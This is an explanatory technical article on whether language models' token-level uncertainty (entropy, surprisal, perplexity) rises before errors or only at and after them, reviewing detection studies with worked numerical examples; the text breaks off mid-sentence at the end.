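# Does a generative model's uncertainty anticipate its errors or only accompany them?

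## How uncertainty is measured and when an error begins

A language model is a neural network that produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. Uncertainty estimation, a branch of machine learning, uses these probabilities and other evidence to judge how far people can trust an output. Two common measures for text are entropy, which describes how widely the probability spreads over the possible next tokens, and perplexity, which describes how improbable the tokens in a stretch of text were.

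Higher uncertainty values tend to accompany wrong outputs. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 solutions to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. For 463 of the problems, the sample contained both right and wrong solutions. The wrong ones had higher mean entropy on 88% of those problems, and the average increase over all 463 was about 112%. But a mean over a finished solution does not show when the extra entropy occurred. It may have come before the mistake, when a warning could still have been useful, at the mistake, or in the text that followed. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when each measure becomes available during generation and when the error begins.

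### Entropy, surprisal and perplexity

Let $x_t$ be the token at position $t$, and let $x_{<t}$ be the prefix, meaning everything the model has received or written before that position, the user's question included. From the prefix the model computes the next-token distribution, a probability $p(v \mid x_{<t})$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

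Surprisal concerns only the token that the sampling procedure actually picks:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over a window of text, here from position $a$ to position $b$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{a:b} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{b-a+1}\sum_{t=a}^{b} s_t\right).$$

The unit of entropy and surprisal is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

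A survey, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), gives the example of a model filling the blank in "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". The model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, so the three words have surprisals of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 nats. Entropy is the average of these surprisals, weighted by the words' probabilities, which is 0.90 nats. It is the surprisal expected, on average, before a word is drawn. If one word had a probability of 0.9 and the other two had 0.05 each, the entropy would fall to about 0.4 nats.

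If the draw produces "raise" and the next two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the perplexity of the three tokens is $(0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.5)^{-1/3}$, or 1.55. If it produces "hold" and the next two tokens have the same probabilities as before, the perplexity is 2.81. The entropy at the first position is 0.90 nats in both cases. Log-likelihood, which is surprisal with the sign reversed, depends on the tokens drawn, while entropy measures the spread over the alternatives, so *HaluNet* (2025), a detector of unsupported answers, uses both. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it cannot distinguish a run of mildly improbable tokens from a single very improbable one.

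The measured uncertainty depends on which distribution a researcher records. Ding and colleagues stored the probabilities over the full vocabulary before the sampling procedure altered them. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) instead computes entropy after applying the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution below 1 and flattens it above 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities in the Bank of Canada example become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.59 nats, although the model is the same.

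People who reach a model through a company's API see even less. *HALT* (2026), a detector built for that situation, uses 20 log-probabilities at each step, those of the selected token and its most likely alternatives. These give the exact surprisal, but the entropy must be estimated from the truncated list, and *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) describes the result as a slight underestimate. A threshold such as "entropy above one nat" therefore does not transfer between set-ups.

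Attention entropy measures how evenly a token's internal representation draws on the preceding text. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found that its peaks do not generally coincide with those of next-token entropy, so results about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

### The order of events at one position

To generate the token at position 40 of an output, the model reads the prefix, which consists of the question and tokens 1 to 39, and computes the distribution for position 40. This distribution determines $H_{40}$. The sampling procedure then selects either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one in proportion to the probabilities. The surprisal $s_{40}$ has a value only after this selection. The token joins the prefix, and the process repeats for position 41.

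Measures over a window come later. The perplexity of tokens 40 to 47 exists only after the draw of token 47. The mean entropy of the same window exists a moment sooner, once the model has computed the distribution for position 47. This matters because many researchers prefer windows to single tokens. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, a method for training models that reason over text and images, found single-token entropy noisy, since it is often high at punctuation and other superficial places. Averages over four to eight tokens served them better for locating the points where the reasoning could branch. For a stretch of $w$ tokens beginning at position $t$, their average is

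$$\frac{H_t + H_{t+1} + \dots + H_{t+w-1}}{w}.$$

The moving average is labelled with $t$, the first position in its window, but its value also depends on the $w-1$ positions after it. With $w = 8$, a spike at token 47 raises every average labelled from 40 to 47, so in a study of timing, uncertainty would appear to rise seven tokens before it did. Labelling each average with its last position removes this false lead.

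An uncertainty score over a whole output is available only once the output is finished, as *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out for methods that score a single generation. This is true of the maximum token entropy as well as the mean, because a later token could still have higher entropy. The peak may also come late. Ding and colleagues use it to choose where to regenerate part of a solution, but they look up to five tokens further back for the sharpest rise because a peak can follow an earlier unstable choice.

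In one sense, entropy always anticipates an error, because the model computes $H_{55}$ before it generates token 55. This is equally true of correct tokens, and no experiment could refute it because it follows from the order of computation. It also provides no advance warning, since no output token comes between the entropy and the error.

In research on reading, *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2022) treated a word's entropy as a measure of what readers anticipate before they identify it, and its surprisal as a measure of what they respond to afterwards. Adding the current word's entropy to a statistical model that already included surprisal improved the prediction of reading times in three of four datasets. However, the probabilities came from GPT-2, a small language model, and not from the readers.

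### Three claims about timing

Several different statements pass under the heading "uncertainty predicts errors", and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that uncertainty accompanies error, meaning that it is high at the erroneous token. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* gives one example, a solution in which the model wrote "x-2=e" and the stray "e" had high next-token entropy. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), which studies long stories that contradict themselves, mean entropy was 1.28 in the erroneous passages and 1.14 over the whole text for one model, and 1.28 and 1.07 for another. The paper concludes that the model "does not err unknowingly", but these averages do not establish that, because they cover the whole of each faulty passage and so mix the token at which the contradiction starts with everything written after it. Snel and Oh (2025), in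 *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, come closer by separating the first token of an unsupported passage from the later ones, but they still make the comparison at the error rather than before it.

A claim of onset forecasting is stronger. The error onset is the first token or step that counts as wrong under a stated labelling rule. The claim is that uncertainty at least one token or step earlier improves the prediction of where the onset will fall. In symbols, for some distance $k \geq 1$,

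$$P(\text{onset at } t \mid U_{t-k}, Z_{t-k}) \neq P(\text{onset at } t \mid Z_{t-k}),$$

where $U_{t-k}$ is the uncertainty signal $k$ tokens before position $t$, and $Z_{t-k}$ is whatever else an observer knows by then, such as the difficulty of the question and the length of the text so far. Much depends on $Z$. Outputs on hard questions may have raised entropy throughout and more errors as well, and without a correction for difficulty any earlier stretch of such an output would look like a forecast. An inequality between probabilities is also only the minimum. For practical use the improvement has to show up on outputs that played no part in fitting the predictor.

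Outcome forecasting is a separate claim, that uncertainty early in a response, say in the first 50 tokens, predicts a wrong final answer. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* examines whether a short prefix can stand in for the full sequence. Such a forecast can work without any information about where the error lies. If entropy is evenly raised from the first token to the last on hard questions, the opening predicts failure but not where the error begins. Conversely, a brief rise in entropy might precede an error late in a long solution, even though the opening looks the same as that of a correct solution. If the error falls within the first 50 tokens, a score over those tokens detects an error that has already happened, even if the final answer is still far off.

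Researchers commonly test all of these claims with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher on the signal than a randomly chosen non-error, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two errors have entropies of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct cases have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The error has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ding and colleagues obtained 0.746 for the mean entropy of whole solutions, which means that a random wrong solution had a higher mean than a random right one about three times in four. The AUROC doesn't take into account when the signal was measured, so it can support a claim about forecasting only if every signal value comes from before the event being predicted.

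If a signal appears at position $s$ and the error onset is at position $d$, the signal's lead is $d - s$, measured in tokens or steps. The signal is leading if its lead is positive, coincident if it is zero, and lagging if it is negative. Entropy at the onset token counts as coincident, even though the model computes it just before sampling that token. A spike in entropy before one mistake does not show that entropy is a leading signal in general, because spikes also occur where no mistake follows.

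### The several dates of an error

The moment of error, $d$ in the subtraction $d - s$, can be defined in several ways. The latest candidate is the wrong final answer. An earlier one is the first false token, where the text first states something untrue. The first invalid step may be at a different position, because a step is a sentence or a line of working and starts some tokens before any falsehood it contains. A step can also be invalid without containing a falsehood, when a true statement does not follow from what precedes it. There may also be a fork earlier than all of these, a position where the choice of token changes the probability that the output ends up correct.

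The finished text doesn't show where a fork occurred, so researchers find forks by resampling. They fix a prefix, have the model complete it many times, and count how many of these completions, called rollouts, end correctly. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled along whole answers from GPT-3.5. At each position they took every sufficiently probable token, sampled a batch of completions from it, extracted the final answers and weighted them by the token's probability. For one factual question, the most likely answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until token 34, where the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Their definition of a forking token covers any large change in outcome, including a switch between two wrong answers, which doesn't change the chance of being right.

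In this invented example, a model is asked how long a pump takes to fill a 240-litre tank at 8 litres a minute while a leak drains 2 litres a minute. The correct answer is 40 minutes. At token 40, the model describes the rate as "total", where "net" was a likely alternative. Entropy spikes at this token and nowhere else. Of 20 rollouts that start just before the token, 16 reach the right answer, compared with 5 of 20 that start just after it. The model makes its first false statement at token 55, in a step that begins at token 48, when it gives the rate as 10 litres a minute. The output ends at token 120 with the answer "24 minutes".

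| Date of the error | Token | Tokens by which the spike precedes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 40 | 0 |
| Start of the first invalid step | 48 | 8 |
| First false token | 55 | 15 |
| Wrong final answer | 120 | 80 |

If entropy spikes at token 40, where the model makes a bad choice that leads to a false statement 15 tokens later, one researcher could correctly report that entropy anticipated the error by 15 tokens, and another that it accompanied the choice that caused the error. A system could use the spike to stop before the false statement appears, but the spike comes too late to prevent the bad choice unless the system can go back and sample token 40 again.

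Twenty rollouts give only a rough estimate, so the drop at token 40 needs a check against chance. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 64 rollouts from every token position it evaluated in mathematical solutions, and it counts a drop only if it exceeds 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. In the tank example, that threshold is 0.32, so the drop from 0.80 to 0.25 counts, but a drop from 16 successes to 12 would not.

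Sampling noise can also shift a fork's apparent position or create a false one. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found in *Forking Fast* that curves based on few rollouts are jagged everywhere, while curves based on hundreds are smooth except at the forks. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. Resampling at wider intervals requires less computation but makes the estimates less accurate. At 30 rollouts per position, the error near forks rose from 0.067 to 0.159 when they resampled every 16 tokens instead of every 4. If we can locate a fork only to within 16 tokens, we can't tell whether a spike in uncertainty came 15 tokens before it or coincided with it.

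The rollout figures also put a limit on the token that caused the drop. The chance of success before token 40 is the average of the chances after each possible token 40, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens. If "total" leaves a chance of 0.25 and every alternative leads to certain success, "total" can have had a probability of at most 0.27; otherwise the average would fall below 0.80. A steep fall at a single token therefore requires a token that was fairly improbable beforehand, with a surprisal here of at least 1.3 nats. Entropy need not be high. Had "net" stood at 0.95 and "total" at 0.05, the entropy would have been only 0.20 nats, and the one sign of trouble would have been the surprisal, after the draw. (The argument concerns true chances and not estimates, and it assumes that the rollouts use the same sampling settings as the original output.)

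Real outputs show similar gaps between the dates. In one solution that Ko and colleagues examined, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, and neither token was the miscalculated number, 443. The chance recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Of the 358 solutions with at least one such drop, 32% still ended with the right answer, so a fork changes the odds of a wrong answer without making one certain.

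When a model gets a short factual answer wrong, it selects the answer and makes the error at the same token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes answer generation as a selection at the first token, where entropy predicts errors in every model it covers, followed by tokens that only complete the selected answer. The study also supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, which repaired about two-thirds of the errors in which that token had been the model's second to fifth choice. If the entire output is a name, there is no earlier text in which a warning could appear. Experiments on such answers can support the view that uncertainty accompanies errors, but they cannot test whether it appears earlier in the output than the error.

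In longer texts, the point where an error begins depends on the annotator. Snel and Oh use a collection of answers in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages, and they warn that such annotation is subjective. The marked passages have a median length of only six to eight tokens. If an annotator marked the start of a passage three tokens later, a signal that had coincided with the start of the error would appear to precede it by three tokens.

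*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such labels can be from the point at which success becomes less likely. The study restarted software-repair agents, programs in which a language model issues one command after another, from intermediate steps of 47 failed runs. It used the restarts to find the step where the chance of success fell most and the point of no return, after which that chance stays close to zero. It then compared these with the first visible symptom, such as an error message, and with the "first mistake" that four leading language models named after reading the record of the run. The estimated chance of success did not fall at 66% of the 162 steps that the models named. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 labels tested. The study tested most labels with 16 restarts on either side,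 so it could have missed small falls, and an agent's step is a far coarser unit than a token. Even so, only 7 of the models' 162 labels matched the step with the largest fall, while 67 came before it and 88 after it. A signal that precedes such a label by several steps may still come after the point of no return.

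## Uncertainty spread over many tokens and surprise at one token

The timing of a warning depends on how uncertainty is spread across tokens, as well as on where a researcher places the error. In distributed indecision, many tokens each have moderate uncertainty. In localised surprise, an otherwise confident stretch contains one improbable token or a short burst of them.

### What an average hides

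Suppose an output has ten tokens with a surprisal of 0.5 nats each, meaning that the model gave each of them a probability of about 0.61. The mean surprisal is 0.5 nats and the perplexity is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. In another output, nine tokens have a surprisal of 0.1 nats (a probability of 0.90) and one has 4.1 nats (a probability of 0.017). The mean and the perplexity are the same as before:

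$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 + 4.1}{10} = 0.5, \qquad e^{0.5} \approx 1.65.$$

The maximum does separate them (0.5 against 4.1 nats), and so does the highest average over four neighbouring tokens (0.5 against 1.1 nats). However, the maximum is the same whether one token reaches 4.1 nats or five do.

The running mean, which averages all the tokens so far, also differs between the two outputs until the end. In the even output, it is 0.5 nats from the first token. If the improbable token comes last in the uneven output, the running mean stays at 0.1 nats through token 9 and reaches 0.5 only at token 10. The final perplexity is the same for both, so it doesn't show whether an output looked uncertain from the start or only at its last token.

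### How entropy and surprisal come apart

If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats, and the surprisal is also 2.08 nats whichever token the sampling procedure picks. Now suppose that one token has a probability of 0.97 and thirty others have 0.001 each. The entropy is

$$-0.97 \log 0.97 - 30 \times 0.001 \log 0.001 \approx 0.24 \text{ nats}.$$

The likely token has a surprisal of only 0.03 nats, but 3% of random draws land on one of the thirty rare tokens, each with a surprisal of 6.9 nats. A sampled token can therefore be very surprising even when there was almost no uncertainty beforehand.

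How often this can happen depends on the sampling procedure. At temperature 1, without truncation, it draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it, so the expected surprisal equals the entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_t \mid x_{<t}] = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\bigl(-\log p(v \mid x_{<t})\bigr) = H_t.$$

Surprisal varies around entropy from token to token, but over a long output their means should be close. The equality between expected surprisal and entropy also limits how often a large surprisal can occur. Because surprisal is never negative, the probability that it reaches some value $a$ is at most $H_t / a$ (Markov's inequality). At an entropy of 0.24 nats, a surprisal of 6.9 nats or more can occur at most 3.4% of the time, and in the example it occurs 3% of the time.

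Greedy decoding selects the token with the lowest surprisal in the vocabulary. Entropy, as an average of all the surprisals, can't be lower than that:

$$s_t^{\text{greedy}} = \min_v \bigl(-\log p(v \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \le H_t.$$

Under greedy decoding, a token's surprisal never exceeds the model's entropy at that position. High surprisal with low entropy occurs only with random sampling or with text that the model did not generate, such as a user's question, a passage from another model or a token that an experimenter inserted.

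Temperatures between 0 and 1 have intermediate effects. In the Bank of Canada example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowers the expected surprisal, still measured with the original probabilities, from 0.90 to 0.69 nats. In the example with thirty rare tokens, the same temperature cuts the chance of drawing one of them from 3% to about 0.003%. Top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, excludes them. Studies that use such settings will find few purely localised surprises, regardless of the model.

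### What each pattern could warn of

A token's surprisal is known only after the token is sampled, so it cannot give advance warning of that token. It could still warn of the token's consequences, as a surprising "total" would have done in the tank example. If the improbable token is itself the mistake, such as a wrong digit in a final answer, surprisal gives no advance warning of the error.

Distributed indecision could build up before a mistake, which makes it the more plausible candidate for an early warning. But it may equally reflect a hard question, or a request such as "write a short poem" that many continuations would satisfy. Ding and colleagues give a decomposition that makes the ambiguity precise. Let $Z$ be the interpretation of the problem that the model is following. Then

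$$H_t = A_t + B_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the average entropy that remains once the interpretation is fixed, and $B_t$ is the mutual information between the next token and the interpretation, which measures how much the interpretations disagree about that token.

If the model is evenly split between adding and subtracting the leak in the tank problem, and each interpretation determines a different next word, then $A_t = 0$ and $B_t = \log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the model has settled on subtraction but is equally likely to continue with "so" or "thus", then $A_t = 0.69$ and $B_t = 0$. The entropy is the same in both cases, but it concerns the solution only in the first. Ding and colleagues offer the decomposition as an intuition and do not estimate its two parts.

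### Averages against peaks

The same study compared three summaries of token entropy on the same 9,951 non-empty solutions to the MATH500 problems. The mean entropy of a solution had an AUROC of 0.746 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.760), the largest rise from one token to the next had 0.724, and the single highest entropy had 0.677. The highest entropy did poorly because it is also high in right solutions, averaging 3.15 nats against 3.79 in wrong ones. An entropy of 3.15 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 23 tokens.

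These averages also show that a single spike does not account for the difference. Mean entropy was 0.371 nats in wrong solutions and 0.177 in right ones, a gap of 0.194 nats per token. In a 400-token solution, for example, that adds up to 78 extra nats, whereas the average peaks differ by 0.64 nats. It would take at least twenty tokens as uncertain as the average peak to make up the total. The extra entropy must therefore be spread over many tokens, although it could still be concentrated in one part of the solution, such as the part after the mistake.

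The AUROCs pool all the questions, so difficulty may confound them. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same question removes this confound, and the median increase in entropy from right to wrong solutions was 84%. Each side of that comparison pools all its tokens, so one very long solution can dominate. Wrong solutions also had higher entropy on questions the model usually solved than on questions it usually failed. If entropy simply measured difficulty, it should have been higher on the questions the model usually failed.

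*EDIS* (2026) counts abrupt changes, defined as differences of more than 0.7 nats between neighbouring tokens. Correct solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 49.3 abrupt changes and wrong ones averaged 82.0. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the averages were 36.9 and 133.8. A one-token spike can count twice, on the way up and on the way down, but even half of these numbers is far more than one spike per solution. Because these are totals per solution, wrong solutions will contain more abrupt changes if they are longer, even if each token is no more likely to produce one.

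For shorter answers, local spikes do add some information beyond the average. *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) grouped answers by their mean risk, where risk is a token-level score for uncertainty during generation. It then split each group by the spike gap, the amount by which the riskiest local region exceeds the answer's mean. Each of the six resulting cells contains 312 or 313 answers.

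| Mean risk | Wrong answers, small spike gap | Wrong answers, large spike gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.4% | 55.4% |
| Middle | 59.1% | 84.3% |
| High | 85.0% | 90.4% |

The matching on mean risk is imperfect. In the low group, the answers with large spikes also had a higher mean, 0.090 against 0.064, which accounts for some of the difference. In the high group they had a lower mean, 0.321 against 0.377, and were still wrong more often, so the mean cannot explain the whole pattern. When Xu and colleagues predicted errors from the mean risk alone, the AUROC was 0.774. The spike gap alone gave 0.761, and the two together gave 0.808.

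It is less clear that the position of the spikes matters. The TRACE score combines an average entropy that gives earlier tokens more weight, the highest average entropy over four neighbouring tokens, and total surprisal divided by the fourth root of the answer's length. When Xu and colleagues moved the values to different positions without changing them, AUROC fell on each of four tasks, but the average fell only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.755. The score was also no better at detecting errors in a single number, name or claim than at detecting incoherent or off-topic answers, with an AUROC of 0.796 for both.

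Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) studied the whole distribution of token entropies, rather than only averages and peaks, in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. They collected 500 answers for each of 80 pairs of a model and a question-answering dataset, and a judge model labelled each answer faithful or hallucinated. They compared the entropy distributions of the two groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. The difference was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 pairs, but the median distance was only 0.100. Because the test pools thousands of tokens, it can detect differences too small to help classify a single answer.

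After subtracting the means, the researchers found a significant difference in all 80 combinations and concluded that the shape of the distribution is a separate signal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because entropy cannot fall below zero and many tokens have entropy close to zero. Suppose that 80% of tokens have zero entropy in both groups, and the rest have 0.5 nats in faithful answers and 1.0 in hallucinated ones. The means are 0.1 and 0.2, and the distance between the distributions is 0.2. Subtracting the means moves the zeros to −0.1 and −0.2, and the distance rises to 0.8. Centring can therefore enlarge a difference that was already there, which may be why it produced more significant results than the raw data.

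Their detection score, the Calibrated Entropy Score, is more informative about the practical gain. It combines the mean entropy $\bar h$ and the maximum $h_{\max}$ of an answer:

$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})},$$

where $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of tokens in a reference set with an entropy of at most $z$. If 80% of the reference tokens lie below an answer's mean and 99% lie below its maximum, the score is 0.89. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version that needs no labels had an AUROC of 0.627 on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 0.606 for perplexity. On TriviaQA it had 0.719 and perplexity had 0.727. Both differences are within the reported standard deviations. Villani and colleagues also calculated these figures on the same answers from which they built the reference set, so performance on new answers could be lower.

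In the study's results for this model and for GPT-4o-mini, perplexity and length-normalised entropy have identical AUROCs, to three decimals, on all eight datasets. Taking an exponential doesn't change a ranking, so this would be expected if both scores came from the same average. The study used greedy decoding, under which a surprising token always has high entropy, so its data can't show whether a surprising token with low entropy signals an error.

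### Why results differ with task and length

Mean entropy has a higher AUROC than maximum entropy on some datasets and a lower one on others, as the table shows. Xu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, and Ding and colleagues used a specialised mathematical model, so the values are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
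| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.746 | 0.677 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 0.816 | 0.763 |
| MLQA | Questions about passages in several languages | 0.697 | 0.745 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 0.796 | 0.820 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.626 | 0.613 |

One reason is that averaging dilutes spikes. A spike that adds 4 nats at one token raises the mean by 0.4 nats in a ten-token answer but by only 0.008 nats in a 500-token solution. A spike in a long solution can therefore go unnoticed unless the score preserves it.

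The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a high value becomes less useful for distinguishing wrong outputs from right ones as outputs get longer. Suppose 1% of tokens have very high entropy for harmless reasons, such as a free choice of wording. A five-token answer then has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a 500-token solution has a 99% chance. This effect of length fits the weak result for peaks on MATH500. It would also fit the advantage of the maximum on TriviaQA, where one name can decide whether an answer is correct.

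Task matters apart from length, because errors differ in how much uncertainty goes with them. The calibrated version, TRACE+, which fits a logistic model to labelled answers, had an AUROC of 0.927 for errors in numbers and arithmetic, 0.836 for wrong names or spans, and 0.607 for unsupported factual claims. A model that has learned a misconception can give it a high probability at every token. On TruthfulQA neither summary of entropy gets far above chance. (Only 86 of the 817 answers were correct, which also makes the estimates less stable.)

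Answer length can itself predict errors. A ten-token answer with a surprisal of 0.5 nats per token has a total of 5 nats, and a forty-token answer with 0.2 nats per token has a total of 8. A score based on the mean ranks the short answer as riskier, while one based on the total ranks the long answer as riskier. On MLQA, Xu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.812 with total surprisal and 0.694 with surprisal per token. Removing answer length from TRACE+ lowered its average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.757. Removing the local entropy features lowered it only to 0.786, and removing the local surprisal features made no difference. TRACE+ remained the best method within groups of short, medium and long answers, so length doesn't explain all of its advantage, though it explains much of it.

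Short sequences also give too few entropies to tell an unusually shaped distribution from an ordinary one. Five tokens give only five, and Villani and colleagues report that their method loses power below about ten tokens.

### Whether entropy falls as a solution proceeds

Averages and peaks don't reflect token order, but a warning has to come from how uncertainty develops. In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted the running mean of entropy in solutions to the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics competition. The curve fell after an initial exploratory phase in correct solutions but stayed high in wrong ones. They first showed this for one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. For the whole dataset, they drew 16 random samples of solutions, separated right from wrong, and averaged the smoothed curves.

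If the difference appeared before the first mistake, it would be evidence that uncertainty spread over many tokens is an early signal of error. The curves don't establish that. They come without the time of the first mistake or an AUROC. They also pool problems, so the correct solutions probably come mostly from easier problems and the wrong ones from harder problems. The researchers resampled the curves to a common length of 501 points, so the midpoint of a 4,000-token solution lines up with the midpoint of a 12,000-token one. Entropy may also fall because the model has already found the answer and is only writing it out.

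A running mean also reacts slowly, so a system that relied on it would detect a change long after it happened. If entropy averages 0.6 nats over the first 1,000 tokens and 0.2 over the next 1,000, the running mean at the end is still 0.4.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that correct solutions have more frequent and larger drops in entropy from one token to the next. They turned this into a reward for training models, with the caution that a drop does not show the corresponding step to be correct. But drops and rises are nearly the same quantity over a whole solution of $T$ tokens, because

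$$\text{total drops} = \text{total rises} + H_1 - H_T.$$

If entropy starts at 1.0 nat and ends at 0.2, the drops exceed the rises by 0.8 nats in total, however long the solution is. Jiang and colleagues measured a ratio of rises to drops of about 1. More and larger drops therefore mean more fluctuation, yet *EDIS* found more abrupt changes in wrong solutions. Differences in the models, the thresholds and the correction for length could explain the disagreement. The plotted curves do not resolve it, because average entropy can decline with or without large fluctuations.

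*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) measures entropy over the tokens of the answer, given the reasoning so far, which is closer to tracking progress on the problem than entropy over the next token of the reasoning. Across seven categories of mathematics, this entropy on average fell faster and stayed lower in correct chains of reasoning than in wrong ones. In the categories with low accuracy, it generally did not fall in the wrong chains, while in the easier categories the clearer difference was that it stayed lower in the correct chains. The wrong chains were also significantly longer, and here too the researchers stretched the curves to a common number of steps.

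Such averages may not describe single solutions. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined individual solutions by Qwen3-8B to AIME2025 problems and found that neither entropy levels nor peaks reliably distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones. Words such as "But" and "Wait" were sometimes more frequent in correct solutions, and some wrong solutions were shorter. These are case studies, so they do not refute a statistical tendency. The paper also counts a step as a peak only if its entropy is more than two standard deviations above the average for that solution, so a solution that is uncertain throughout need not have more peaks than a confident one.

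### Detectors that learn from the sequence

Some researchers train a classifier on the sequence of values instead of choosing a summary in advance. In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated answers to biomedical, trivia and quiz-show questions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and recorded the entropy at each token. They trained a small neural network of about 650,000 parameters on the first 64 values to classify each answer as correct or hallucinated. Its attention mechanism gives some positions more weight than others, so it can respond to a brief spike or a long plateau. They report that it outperformed classifiers trained on the language model's internal states when the test questions came from a different dataset.

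*HALT* adds features that separate surprise from indecision, including the rank of the selected token among the most likely ones and the entropy among the alternatives once the selected token is left out. The detector also tracks changes in the binary entropy between the selected token and its most likely alternative. Binary entropy alone would not be enough, because the formula uses the same two probabilities whichever token is selected. In the example with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.001, it is about 0.008 nats whether the procedure picks the likely token or a rare one, but the rank differs.

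A detector can learn from the order of token entropies without predicting errors before they occur. Vathul and colleagues use a bidirectional network, which processes the entropies from first to last and from last to first, so its representation of token 10 also depends on tokens 11 to 64. If the wrong name is at token 12, the network can use the entropies at that token and all later ones.

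## What uncertainty does where an error begins and afterwards

A detector that processes a finished answer can use uncertainty from any part of it. To learn when the uncertainty rose, researchers have to find where each error starts and compare the uncertainty of the tokens before and after that point.

### Lining up outputs at the error onset

Suppose one output goes wrong at token 30 and another at token 210. Onset alignment assigns both tokens the relative position 0. Tokens 29 and 209 become position −1, and tokens 31 and 211 become position +1. If $d_i$ is the onset in output $i$, and $N_r$ is the number of outputs that have a token at relative position $r$, the aligned average is

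$$\bar H(r) = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i} H_{i,\,d_i+r}.$$

A leading signal raises this curve at negative values of $r$, a coincident one at 0, and a lagging one only at positive values. Averaging over outputs rescaled to the same length cannot separate these cases. Mistakes occur at different relative positions in different outputs, so even a spike that always coincides with the mistake is spread across the whole averaged curve.

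An aligned curve can still mislead. Part of its slope may reflect a change in which outputs the average includes, since only outputs with an onset after token 100 contribute to position −100 and only long erroneous passages contribute to position +20. An average entropy rise of 0.5 nats can also come from a rise of 0.5 nats in every output, or from a rise of 4 nats in one output out of eight and none in the others. In the second case, an alarm based on entropy would miss most of the errors.

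Researchers also need to compare the curve with one from correct text. Correct text has no error onset, so they must choose a position to stand in for it. Entropy tends to be high at the start of a word or phrase, where many continuations are possible, and false claims usually start there too. If the comparison uses random tokens, many of which fall mid-word, part of the difference will come from the structure of language rather than the error.

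### The first false token and the ones after it

Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied source material, in which annotators marked the passages that the source does not support. They recomputed the next-token distributions for four open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Llama 2, each with 1,395 to 1,953 marked passages. They grouped the marked tokens by position in the passage and compared each group with the unmarked tokens.

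Entropy distinguished the first token of an unsupported passage fairly well, with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. It hardly distinguished the later tokens, for which the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. None of the other signals that the researchers computed from the models' output did well at every position.

The drop occurs because entropy measures uncertainty about the next token given the prefix, whether the prefix is true or false. Suppose a source does not name the architect of a museum, and a model writes that the architect was Frank Lloyd Wright. Before "Frank", the model could have continued with many names, so the entropy may be high. Once "Frank" is in the prefix, "Lloyd" is likely, and after "Frank Lloyd" there is almost no alternative to "Wright". The last two tokens are as false as the first, but the model generates them with little uncertainty.

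The entropy of a whole phrase of $m$ tokens makes the same point, because it is the sum of the expected entropies at its tokens:

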